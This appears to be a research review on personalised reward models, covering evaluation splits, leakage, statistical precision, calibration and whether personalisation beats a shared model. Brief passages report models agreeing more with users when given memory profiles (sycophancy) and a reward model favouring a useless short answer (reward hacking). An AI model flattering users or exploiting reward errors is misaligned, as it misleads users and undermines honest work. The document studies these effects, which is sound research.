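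Two recent papers treat holding back on personalization as a decision the system has to make. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) labels each known preference "apply" or "suppress" depending on the request. Hanne's liking for short answers would apply to a spreadsheet question but not to a letter she is writing for someone else. *Less Is Personal* (2026) trains a model to decide whether it needs a user's history at all and when to stop reading it. During training, the method checks whether the selected records improve the response over using none, then replaces a record with one on similar content from another user. If the response is just as good, the original record was useful for its information about the topic rather than about the user.

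### When the profile makes a model agree

Even an accurate profile can do harm if the model uses it to decide what is true. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that three models agreed with users more when given memory profiles, by 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the rise in inappropriate agreement averaged 7 percentage points but ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The rise was the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. Another person's profile had little effect, so better inference about the user wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers suggest withholding profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement.

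### Requirements that should not vary by user

Besides respecting the legal and company limits discussed earlier, an assistant should be accurate, do what the user asks and correct dangerous mistakes, whatever the user's tastes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes satisfying users' preferences subject to constraints, such as exposing users to diverse viewpoints. It also argues that people should be able to see, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them.

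These requirements need explicit protection, because training on one person's choices can make a model worse at meeting them. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model that had been trained for safety and reasoning on individual users' choices. On two of three datasets, it predicted those choices better but became substantially worse at both safety and reasoning.

If a fixed requirement is added to the personal reward as one more term, a strong personal preference can outweigh it. Suppose an incomplete response scores 9 for personal fit, a complete one scores 5, and completeness is worth 3 points. The incomplete response wins by 9 to 8. In *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a separate model gives each response a 1 if it completes the task and a 0 if it doesn't, and training multiplies the personal score by this number instead of adding it. The incomplete response then gets 0 and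 the complete one 5.

This shapes what the model learns but doesn't check its later responses. A system that uses best-of-N can discard every response that fails the fixed requirements, then rank the rest by the personal reward. If none passes, it can return a standard response or decline to answer.

The checker has to be very reliable, because the personal reward may favour the responses that should have failed. Suppose four of eight responses endorse a user's false belief, and the checker misses each one independently with 5% probability. At least one false response then gets through 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time. If the user likes agreement, the personal reward will score that response highest, and the system will choose it.

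## How are personalised reward models tested on seen and unseen users?

Researchers test a personalised reward model on held-out choices. The score depends on the model and on how they select the users, prompts and response pairs.

### The standard procedure

*One Adapts to Any* follows steps that most papers share:

1. Split the users at random into seen and unseen. For PRISM, the paper keeps the 1,287 participants with at least six conversations and puts half in each group.
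2. Split each user's comparisons into one half for learning and one for testing. For an unseen user, the learning half is the reference set.
3. Train the shared part of the model, such as the basis rewards, on the seen users' learning halves only.
4. Freeze the shared part and infer each unseen user's weights from their reference set.
5. Compute pairwise accuracy on the test pairs.
6. Repeat with new random splits and average the results. The paper does this 20 times.

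A score of 65% for unseen users is evidence of personalisation only if a good shared model, trained on the same data, scores lower on the same pairs. Lee and colleagues, for example, add the seen users' reference comparisons to the training data of the methods they compare with VRF, so that VRF isn't trained on choices missing from the other methods' data.

### How information leaks into the test

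PRISM's conversations continue from the response the participant rated highest. If an early turn is in the test set and a later turn of the same conversation is in the reference set, the later prompt can contain the right answer to the test pair. Keeping all turns of a conversation in the same set prevents this leak.

Prompts can also appear in both the training and test data. Lee and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM has about 108,000 comparisons but only 9,402 prompts. The seen users' training halves alone contain 45,000 comparisons, so each prompt appears there almost five times on average. If each user's prompts were a random sample, more than 99% of all prompts would appear in training, so the model could have learned which responses to them most users like. Lee and colleagues don't report reserving any prompts for testing, whereas Xu and colleagues test on 1,000 prompts that they kept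 out of training. Familiar prompts help shared models too, so they may raise every method's score without changing the ranking. But a test with familiar prompts doesn't measure how well a model judges responses to new questions, which an assistant has to do.

A third leak comes from choosing a method's settings by its score on the unseen users. Lee and colleagues searched over 240 combinations of learning rate, number of basis rewards and four other settings, but they don't say which users' data they used to choose among them. If all 240 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best one would still score about 1.4 points above average, which is more than many of the gaps between published methods. Choosing settings on a separate group of users would avoid this. Xu and colleagues remove one such choice by always reporting the model from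 the last round of training, even if an earlier one scored higher.

The model may also have been trained on some of the test data before the experiment. Many methods build on reward models that others have trained on public comparisons, and some of those comparisons could be in the test set.

### What "unseen" means in each dataset

The table gives typical numbers for unseen users. The first three rows come from Lee and colleagues and the last from Choi and colleagues.

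| Dataset | Who makes the choices | Unseen users | Reference comparisons each | Test comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people talking to chatbots | 623 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| TL;DR | Real annotators judging summaries | 20 | 50 | 1,146 |
| PersonalLLM | Mixtures of ten reward models | 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | Two or four invented types | 100 | 8 or 16 | 50 |

In PRISM, an unseen user is a new person with their own questions. This is the closest of the four to a new customer, although everyone comes from the same pool of paid participants. The unseen users in TL;DR are also real people, but there are only 20 of them and they all do the same narrow task. A model that predicts their taste in summaries well could still be poor at predicting what they want from a chatbot.

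PersonalLLM simulates its users. Each prompt comes with eight responses, each scored by ten existing reward models. Each user is assigned ten random weights that add up to 1, one for each reward model, and prefers responses with higher weighted scores. A parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. At α = 0.001, which Lee and colleagues call "very diverse", a user's largest weight averages more than 99%, so almost every user has the preferences of a single reward model. With 1,000 seen users, about 100 of them then have nearly the same preferences as any given unseen user.

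Poddar and colleagues built UF-P from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each type of user always picks the response rated higher on one particular quality. UF-P-2 has the helpfulness and honesty types, and UF-P-4 has all four. Choi and colleagues' unseen users are new members of the same types. Wang and colleagues test on the same two or four users they trained on, changing only the prompts.

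These simulated users are a weaker test than new people, because every taste in the test was also in the training data. If the two types of user in UF-P-2 disagree about every pair of responses, a model that can recognise which response is more helpful and which is more honest can tell the types apart from a single comparison.

### The same name can refer to different tests

On PersonalLLM, a shared reward model predicts about 90% of choices in Lee and colleagues' paper but about 50% in Wang and colleagues'. Both papers used a language model with roughly half a billion parameters, so model size can't explain the difference.

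Lee and colleagues' score is so high because of how they choose response pairs, which their data appendix describes. For each user and prompt, they pair the response the user would rank first out of eight with the one the user would rank last. The two usually differ greatly in score, and a response at the bottom of one user's ranking is rarely near the top of another's. Suppose half the variation in a user's scores comes from quality that everyone values and half from personal taste. A shared model that predicted the common half perfectly would order 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, but about 96% of the best-against-worst pairs, which leaves little for personalisation to add.

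Wang and colleagues don't explain in their appendix how they picked the two responses. The shared model's score of 50% suggests that users split about evenly on these pairs. If the ten reward models had agreed on ordinary differences in quality, a shared model could have learned those differences and scored higher.

Shared models score differently on UF-P-2 because papers use different versions of the dataset. Poddar and colleagues' version leaves out every pair on which the two user types agree, so a shared model can be right for only one type on each pair and scores about 50%. Choi and colleagues built their version from the UF-P-4 pairs, which include many on which the helpfulness and honesty types agree. Their shared model correctly predicted 74.5% of choices on those pairs and 49.9% on the disputed ones, or 61.8% overall. Kim and Kim's shared model also scored about 62% on UF-P-2, which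 would make sense if their version kept pairs on which the types agree.

TL;DR has the same problem. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with simple two-way preferences about style, 10 training users and 31 new ones. PAL predicted 87% of choices on this version, but only about 66% for the unseen annotators in *One Adapts to Any*, even though that paper used a far larger language model. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if their pairs were built in the same way.

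### How precise is a score?

Rezk and colleagues' main PRISM results use 139 new users with one test pair each, because some of their other measurements were expensive to compute. If a model gets 70% of these right, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 139) ≈ 0.039

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 8 points, on either side, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 78%.

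They also report accuracy on all of the new users' test pairs, where their shared model scored 64.5%, compared with 77.9% on the single pairs. All nine reward models they tested scored 3 to 13 points higher on the single pairs, so those pairs were clearly easier. Chance alone would rarely produce a 13-point gap. The gap may be because the single pairs came mostly from the start of conversations, where the responses are from different models and differ more.

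More test pairs per user help, but only up to a point, because choices by the same person aren't independent evidence about people in general. If true accuracy varies between users with variance v, the standard error of the average is

√((v + (p(1 − p) − v)/n) / m)

where p is the average accuracy, m the number of users and n the number of test pairs per user. Suppose p is 62% and users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. With Lee and colleagues' numbers of unseen users, the 95% interval is ±1.3 points for PRISM and ±2.3 for TL;DR, even though TL;DR has four times as many test pairs. Treating all the TL;DR pairs as independent would give ±0.6, which is far too confident.

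The "±" in results tables is usually the standard deviation over repeated runs with different random seeds, which change the model's starting parameters and sometimes the data split. Xu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for the difference between methods, but they resample only five runs. Both measures show whether a result depends on the seed, but not whether it would hold for 40 other annotators. Researchers can estimate that uncertainty by resampling whole users, each with all of their comparisons.

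Comparing two models on the same pairs gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose that, of 1,000 independent pairs, both models are right on 600, both are wrong on 300, only model A is right on 60, and only model B is right on 40. A leads by 66% to 64%, and the standard error of that 2-point lead is about 1 point because the models differ on only 100 pairs. If each model had its own set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 2 points.

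### Whose accuracy goes into the average?

Suppose a model gets 4 of Hanne's 10 test pairs right and 72 of another user's 90. Its accuracy is 76% averaged over pairs but 60% averaged over users, because the average over users gives Hanne's 40% the same weight as the other user's 80%. The average over pairs is the chance of getting a random comparison right, and people who rate a lot dominate it. The average over users better describes how well the system serves a typical user, though it is noisier when some users have only a few test pairs.

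Lee and colleagues average over pairs, while *One Adapts to Any* averages over users. Xu and colleagues' results for Chatbot Arena mix the two in one column. The results for VPL and PAL are averaged over pairs, because their developers' released code works that way, and those for the other methods are averaged over users. With only 38 users in that test, this could change the ranking of the methods.

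Combining accuracy for seen and unseen users can hide poor accuracy on one group. In Lee and colleagues' test on PersonalLLM at α = 0.001, PReF correctly predicted 94% of choices for seen users but 81% for unseen users, an average of 88%. Wang and colleagues' PersonalLLM test has 1,000 comparisons from 100 seen users and 1,000 from 20 unseen users, but they report only the combined accuracy. A score of 61% could therefore mean 61% for both groups, or 70% for seen users and 52% for unseen users.

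Even a separate average for unseen users can hide people for whom the method fails, which is why *One Adapts to Any* also reports accuracy for the worst-served tenth. But with about nine test pairs per person, luck can make that figure very low, as the earlier PRISM example showed. It is fairer to use half of each user's test pairs to find the worst-served users and the other half to measure their accuracy. If they were just unlucky, their score on the second half will return to the average. For a tenth of Lee and colleagues' unseen PRISM users, the second half would contain about 280 pairs, giving a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure. In TL;DR, each person's accuracy is much more certain, but a tenth of 20 users is only two people.

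### The ceiling set by inconsistent choices

In the earlier example with one unknown weight, Hanne picked the response that suited her better 65% of the time. A model with her exact weights would always predict that response, so it would also be right 65% of the time. No model can do better on such pairs except by luck. Over a whole test set, the highest expected accuracy is the average of max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the first response in a pair.

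Researchers can estimate the ceiling on accuracy by asking people to judge the same pairs twice. In the small study described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices, which would put the ceiling at 80% if all pairs were equally difficult. But if people were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also repeat 68% of their choices (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), and the ceiling would be only 68%. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two figures.

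That study had only 75 comparisons, so the repeat rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Its pairs also differed from those in PRISM and TL;DR. Without repeated judgements from PRISM's own participants, nobody can tell whether 65% accuracy on PRISM is close to the ceiling or well below it.

Noise in the training data doesn't impose the same limit, because a model can average out mistakes there. Xu and colleagues reversed 20% of the training labels in PersonalLLM, and PerSPL still scored 84.7%. If they had also reversed 20% of the test labels, even a perfect model would be expected to score only 80%, since it would be marked wrong on every reversed label.

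If simulated users always follow their rule, a reward model could in principle predict 100% of their choices, but the language model it is built on may be unable to detect the qualities they care about. Choi and colleagues measured this with an "oracle", a separate reward model for each type of user, trained with full knowledge of who belonged to which type. Using a 2-billion-parameter language model, the oracle predicted only 64.5% of seen users' choices on their UF-P-2 and 61.5% on UF-P-4. Most of these errors come from misjudging the text, so better inference about the user couldn't remove them. The oracle's accuracy isn't a strict limit, since CoPL scored 62.6% on UF-P-4, but it helps show how much room is left for personalisation.

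### Are the probabilities right?

Pairwise accuracy ignores how confident a model is. The Brier score takes confidence into account by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability that the user picks the first response, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If the model gives Hanne a 62% chance of picking the short answer, the squared error is 0.38² = 0.14 if she does and 0.62² = 0.38 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

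With 100 training comparisons per seen user on TL;DR, Lee and colleagues' shared reward model scored 0.260 and VRF scored 0.239, where lower is better. The shared model ordered nearly 60% of pairs correctly, but it was so overconfident when wrong that always predicting 50% would have scored better. On PRISM, the shared model scored 0.240 and VRF scored 0.224, so even VRF was only slightly more informative than always predicting 50%.

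For expected calibration error, which appeared earlier in the results for VRF, Lee and colleagues sort predictions into ten bins of equal width. The formula is

Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, p_b is the average predicted probability in the bin and f_b is the observed frequency. If a bin's predictions average 70% and the event happens 60% of the time, that bin contributes 10 points multiplied by its share of the predictions.

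A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If the researcher puts the two responses in random order, a model that always predicts 50% has almost no calibration error, even though it can't tell the responses apart. Its Brier score, however, is worse than that of a calibrated model that can. Pooling users can also hide errors that matter for personalisation. Suppose a model makes the same number of predictions for each of two users, all with 70% confidence, and is right 90% of the time for one and 50% for the other. The pooled predictions look perfectly calibrated, but the model is underconfident about the first user and overconfident about the second. Nine test pairs per user are too few to check calibration for each PRISM user separately, but researchers could group users by the size of their reference sets and check each group.

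### What a sound report should state

Readers can judge a result for unseen users only if the paper states:

- how many seen and unseen users there were, and how many reference and test comparisons each had;
- whether the unseen users are real people, new mixtures or members of types that were in the training data;
- how the researchers picked the two responses in each pair, and which pairs they removed;
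- whether any prompts, responses or conversations appear on both sides of a split;
- whose data they used to choose the settings;
- separate scores for seen and unseen users, next to a shared model's scores on the same pairs;
- whether the average is over pairs or users, with an interval that reflects the number of users;
- how often people repeat their own choices on such pairs, if anyone has measured it;
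- a Brier score or log-loss, if the system will rely on the probabilities.

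## Do personalised reward models beat one shared model on unseen users?

Some personalised reward models beat a shared model on unseen users when users have sharply opposed tastes. On real people's choices, the best methods usually beat a well-trained shared model by three percentage points or less, and many personalised methods do worse than the shared model.

### The scores side by side

The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, with seen users first and unseen users second. If a cell has only one figure, it is for unseen users. Scores are comparable only within a row.

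| Test | Shared model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM (most diverse) | 90.3 / 90.5 | 86.4 / 86.9 | 88.8 / 89.3 | 89.4 / 88.6 | PReF 94.4 / 81.1, VRF 95.6 / 95.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 60.0 / 60.2 | 59.6 / 58.8 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 60.4 / 59.7 | VRF 62.1 / 61.6 |
| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | 64.3 / 64.2 | 64.6 / 64.0 | 61.7 / 61.4 | 63.0 / 63.1 | MRM 64.8 / 64.9 |
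| *One Adapts to Any*, TL;DR | 67.8 / 67.8 | 67.6 / 67.7 | 65.8 / 65.9 | 68.1 / 68.6 | MRM 68.7 / 69.0 |
| Rezk and colleagues, PRISM | 64.5 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.3 | PReF 62.7 |
| Rezk and colleagues, TL;DR | 73.7 | 68.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 | PReF 65.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, TL;DR | 63.2 / 64.3 | 57.0 / 56.9 | 56.9 / 56.4 | 65.3 / 68.4 | MRM 70.0 / 69.8, PerSPL 70.7 / 70.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 80.3 / 78.1 | 64.9 / 61.9 | 58.4 / 58.4 | 81.3 / 78.4 | MRM 80.7 / 77.2, PerSPL 83.0 / 81.0 |

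In the PersonalLLM test, nearly every simulated user's preferences match one of ten reward models, so a personalised model has many differences between users to learn. Yet all four earlier methods score below the shared model on unseen users. PReF scores lowest on these users, although it beats the shared model by 4 points on seen users. One likely reason is that each unseen user supplied only 9 comparisons, compared with 45 for each seen user. VRF is the only method that beats the shared model on both seen and unseen users.

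On PRISM, VRF's lead for unseen users shrinks to 1.4 points. The test has about 5,700 pairs from unseen users. If the two models differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance in which pairs were tested. The lead also depends on how VRF is trained. Without its variance-attenuated loss, VRF falls 2 points below the shared model. Fine-tuning only small add-on modules, which takes less compute, lowers VRF's score to 60.6%. A language model 13 times as large, fine-tuned the same way, reaches only 61.2%.

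MRM leads by 0.7 points on PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* also reports a version of MRM that scores 65.2%, one point above the shared model, but this version starts from a newer pretrained reward model than most of the methods it is compared with.

VPL, PAL and LoRe each appear in three PRISM tests by different research groups. In eight of these nine comparisons, the shared model does better on unseen users. The exception is in Lee and colleagues' test, where PAL beats the shared model by 0.6 points.

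### Clear wins on one dataset and none on another

Rezk and colleagues compared existing methods and didn't propose a personalised reward model of their own. On TL;DR, PAL beat the shared model by 13 points and LoRe by 9. Each of these users simply preferred one of two styles, so a few comparisons could show which one.

On PRISM, no personalised method beat the shared model. PReF came closest, 1.8 points behind. For LoRe, the table shows the better of its two training procedures on PRISM; the other scored 56.5%. Two methods that gave each user their own small network were right only about half the time.

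The third dataset was Pref-LaMP, which Rezk and colleagues built from researchers' abstracts and titles. The model has to score an author's real title above the title of a paper on a similar topic. The best shared model and one version of LoRe both scored 85.0%, while the other personalised methods scored between 44% and 67%. New users had about 49 comparisons each, several times as many as in PRISM. But a model with no information about the author can often find the right title by matching it to the abstract, so there may be little personal taste to learn.

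The result on PRISM also depends on which shared model is the baseline. Rezk and colleagues trained a second shared model that averages its scores over all the tokens in a response instead of scoring the response at its last token. Its accuracy was 59.2%, 5 points lower than the first model's. Against this weaker baseline, PReF, PAL, VPL and the better version of LoRe would all have counted as successes.

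### Gains depend on disagreement between users

Dong and colleagues measured how often users disagreed in three datasets, then compared eight methods on them, mostly using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In their version of PersonalLLM, each of eight reward models plays one user. Their TL;DR data comes from the five annotators who contributed the most.

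The most accurate method, Personalized RM, learns an embedding for each user and trains on predictions made both with and without it. The table shows accuracy for seen users with the most training data.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% disagree with the majority | Shared model | Separate model per user | Personalized RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
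| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Personalized RM beats the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. The datasets fall in the same order when ranked by how often anyone disagrees, but not when ranked by strong disagreement, which is more common in TL;DR than in PersonalLLM. Three datasets are too few to tell which measure better predicts the gain. TL;DR is also the only one with real people, who sometimes choose inconsistently, and this noise may partly explain why its gain is small.

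On TL;DR, the majority's choice matches each annotator's own choice 81–87% of the time. The shared model is right only 64% of the time, so many of its errors are failures to predict what most annotators prefer, rather than a result of personal taste. The 81–87% range somewhat overstates agreement because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would match their own majority 69% of the time.

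Lee and colleagues' PersonalLLM results are cleaner evidence about the effect of disagreement between users, because only the diversity of the simulated users varied. VRF's lead over the shared model for unseen users grew from 1.8 points with the most similar users to 3.7 and then 4.6 with the most diverse. But VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF trailed the shared model at every level of diversity, so disagreement alone doesn't ensure that a personalised model beats a shared one.

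Identifying the user in the prompt isn't enough either. One of Dong and colleagues' methods, which adds the user's ID to the prompt, scored 50% on P-SOUPS, no better than guessing, even though Personalized RM reached 86% on the same users.

### New users and a user with unusual tastes

Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new users only on PersonalLLM. The best method was Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small network on many users to predict a person's choices from their earlier comparisons. It scored 83% with 30 comparisons from a new user and 85% with 100 or 300, while the shared model scored 74%. A separate model trained on a user's full data also scored 85%.

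Simpler ways of adapting didn't help. Fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's comparisons gave 71–73%, slightly worse than not fine-tuning it. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%.

GPO's large lead over the shared model shrank or disappeared in other tests. In *One Adapts to Any*, GPO tied with the shared model on unseen PRISM users and led by 0.2 points on TL;DR. It led by only 0.6 points in Xu and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, where the users are simulated, so the use of simulated users doesn't fully explain the large lead. How researchers build the users and response pairs also matters.

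An average can also hide large differences between users. GPO and the shared model both averaged 72% accuracy across Dong and colleagues' eight simulated users. But for one user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, the shared model predicted 35% of choices correctly, Personalized RM 57%, a separate model 71% and GPO 81%. For another user, GPO predicted only 46% correctly and the shared model 82%.

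In the same test, VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places for every user. One would expect this if VPL's description of the user had collapsed, but Dong and colleagues didn't check for that.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Fine-tuning on individual users' choices can make a reward model worse at safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues measured this with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones, for example a refusal above a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, the model was right on 92% of safety pairs and 84% of reasoning pairs. The table shows its accuracy after fine-tuning, with safety first and reasoning second.

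| Fine-tuned model | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 83% / 75% | 87% / 83% | 70% / 58% |
| Separate model per user | 88% / 83% | 93% / 84% | 82% / 77% |
| Shared model with user ID | 83% / 75% | 93% / 83% | 70% / 54% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax". The separate models lost up to 10 points of accuracy, on safety for P-SOUPS. But the shared model, trained on the same choices without personalisation, lost 22 points there and did worse than the separate models in every other column. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on choices that have little to do with safety or reasoning, whether or not the model is personalised.

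The losses could be different for a factorised model, where the choices of a new user like Hanne change only her weights on the shared basis rewards. Her choices can still result in too little weight on a basis reward that reflects safety.

### Why do the results conflict?

The results conflict partly because both studies use the name PRISM for different data. PReF's developers tested it on simulated PRISM participants, whose judgements overlap as the method requires. Rezk and colleagues used the real participants' choices, which hardly overlap, so PReF's failure in their test doesn't contradict its earlier success.

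Rezk and colleagues also blame missing shared baselines and code that doesn't reproduce published results. For example, they report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results because of data preparation errors.

Their versions of the methods may have been at a disadvantage, though. They redesigned PReF so that it could score a single response. They trained LoRe without the pretrained reward model that its developers start from, and reused most of their TL;DR settings on PRISM. These changes can't fully explain LoRe's results. In *One Adapts to Any*, LoRe had a pretrained reward model to build on and still scored 1.1 points below the shared model on PRISM.

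Weak baselines can bias results in either direction. In Xu and colleagues' tests, VPL and PAL ran on much older and smaller language models than the other methods, so their low scores aren't good evidence against personalisation. The shared model also seems poorly trained. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses with simulated users, it scored 63.2% for unseen users, while the pretrained reward model it was built on scored 67.4% without further training.

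Xu and colleagues and *One Adapts to Any* ran almost the same test on TL;DR, but LoRe's lead over the shared model for unseen users was 4.1 points in the first and 0.8 in the second. These leads differ almost entirely because of the shared model, which scored 64.3% in the first test and 67.8% in the second. The other scores differed by at most 0.2 points, with 64.6% and 64.5% for the same pretrained reward model, 68.4% and 68.6% for LoRe, and 69.8% and 69.6% for MRM.

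Researchers who develop personalised models mostly accept that earlier methods did poorly, but they disagree about the cause. *One Adapts to Any* attributes this to scarce feedback from each user and proposes learning a better starting point. Lee and colleagues blame methods that estimate each user in isolation and ignore uncertainty. Kang cites the conflict between Rezk and colleagues' results and those in the LoRe and PReF papers, and offers the diversity condition described earlier as a way to tell when personalisation works. But Kang's simulations don't include a shared model for comparison or measure the diversity of PRISM's users.

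Scarce data can't fully explain the small gains on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues had thousands of comparisons from each of their five annotators, but Personalized RM led the shared model by only 4 points. It led by 6 points with 10,000 training comparisons and trailed by 2 with 1,000. More data helped at first, but limited disagreement among annotators or inconsistent choices probably kept the lead small after that.

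Simulated users may also suit the methods too well, because PersonalLLM's users have the linear rewards that factorised methods assume. This match doesn't guarantee success, since LoRe and PReF both did worse than the shared model on unseen users in Lee and colleagues' test. It could still have helped VRF, which led by 4.6 points on PersonalLLM and 1.4 on PRISM. But the simulated users also choose consistently and disagree in known ways, and no experiment here changes the form of their rewards alone.

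Later reruns by other groups give mixed support. When Xu and colleagues tested MRM in October 2026, it beat their shared model on TL;DR but fell 0.9 points below it for unseen users on Chatbot Arena. Their own method, PerSPL, led by 2.9 points there. The Chatbot Arena test has only 571 comparisons per run, so if two models disagreed on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference would be at least 1.9 points.

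*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026) reran six personalised methods on data from Amazon, Yelp and Google. Each method picked one of 64 candidate texts and was scored on how closely its pick matched a reference text. The paper's own ranking model, which needs no preference comparisons, did as well as the best of the six. Another of the six, which asks a language model to judge the candidates using a description of the user, did no better than a judge without the description.

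For PRISM, the evidence doesn't show whether personalisation is limited by too little data per person or too little disagreement between people. Participants rarely judged the same pairs of responses, so researchers can't directly measure how often two of them would disagree. Researchers could test this by having a group of people judge the same pairs, repeating some of those pairs later, and collecting a few hundred comparisons from each person. The shared pairs would show how much people disagree, and the repeated pairs would show how much of that disagreement is noise. Refitting the models to 5, 50 and 500 comparisons per person would then show how much of the remaining disagreement each method can learn.

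## Does a more accurate reward model give a user better responses?

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model picks the response a user prefers from two existing ones, but an assistant has to write a new response, which is usually the only one the user sees. A more accurate reward model helps the user only if it leads to better responses, and tests so far have found little evidence that it does.

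### Why ranking responses differs from producing them

In the simplest case, a more accurate reward model should give a user better responses. Suppose a system writes eight answers to a question from Hanne, the hypothetical user, and shows her the one with the highest reward. Assume the answers' values to her follow a bell curve and the reward is the value plus random error. If the reward model orders 60% of pairs of these answers correctly, the answer she sees is on average 0.44 standard deviations better than a random one. At 65%, the gain is 0.65, and with a perfect reward model, it would be 1.42.

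A more accurate reward model gives a user better responses only if researchers measure accuracy on the same kind of answers that the system chooses between. In PRISM's opening turns, the responses come from different language models, while a best-of-N system usually picks from one model's answers, which are more alike. A reward model may do well on PRISM by recognising short answers, but that doesn't help it choose between eight equally short candidates.

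The errors are also partly systematic. Suppose Hanne's choices favour brevity, but no training pair contains an answer of fewer than 30 words. The reward model may then give its highest score to a three-word answer that she would find useless. A test set rarely contains such an answer, but a system that searches for high rewards will pick it whenever the language model produces it, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

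Reward-guided decoding is harder still, because the reward model has to score unfinished text. In the version that Rezk and colleagues tested, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and each one gets the score

log(probability) + λ × reward

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. The system adds the token with the highest score and repeats the process. Suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Their logarithms are −0.69 and −1.20, so with λ = 1 the second token wins only if its reward is more than 0.51 higher. But a few words into an answer about a wine stain, it is often impossible to tell whether the answer will be short or long. A reward model trained on finished answers may give such a fragment almost any score.

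### Policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy to test the reward model and the language model together. For each held-out comparison, they add up the decoding scores of all the tokens in each response. Policy accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response the user chose has the higher total.

On their version of TL;DR, LoRe had a pairwise accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. A method that gives each user a small network had a pairwise accuracy of 77%, but its policy accuracy was only 50–55%, depending on the language model. The language models alone had a policy accuracy of 62–65%, so adding this reward made their ranking worse. PAL, the most accurate reward model on this dataset, doesn't support guided decoding.

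The researchers compared the two measures using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On TL;DR, τ was 0.31 with the smallest of three language models and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger two. On PRISM, it was between 0.17 and 0.29. A τ of 0.08 means that the two measures put only 54% of pairs in the same order.

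These correlations are imprecise because only eight methods have both scores on TL;DR. Even if the two measures were unrelated, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.29 by chance. The true relationship could therefore be absent, weak or fairly strong. Much of the agreement also comes from LoRe. Without it, the two measures put only 10 of the remaining 21 pairs of methods in the same order for the smallest language model.

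Policy accuracy, as the paper defines it, also depends on length. Log-probabilities are negative, so every extra token lowers a response's total unless the reward makes up for it. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token response scores 50 points higher than a 150-token one before the reward is added. When the researchers score the language model alone, they average over tokens, which removes this advantage, so the scores with and without a reward aren't fully comparable. Policy accuracy is still a ranking measure, as they acknowledge. A system could rank two existing responses correctly and write a third that the user dislikes.

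### Comparing generated titles with the author's own

Pref-LaMP, the dataset of researchers' abstracts and titles, can be used to test the generated text directly. The system writes a title for an abstract, and the main measure, ROUGE-1, scores it by how many words it shares with the title the abstract's author chose. If a six-word generated title shares three words with the author's six-word title, it scores 50 out of 100.

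The table shows results for new users with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Shared reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 |
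| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Author's examples in the prompt, random | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Author's examples in the prompt, retrieved | – | – | 48.9 |

Titles generated with the shared reward model and with LoRe are equally close to the authors' own, even though the shared model's pairwise accuracy is 19 points higher. PReF ranks titles about as well as chance, yet the titles it produces score only 0.2 points lower. Across all the methods and four sizes of language model, the rank correlation (τ) between ROUGE-1 and either kind of accuracy was slightly negative, from −0.16 to −0.02.

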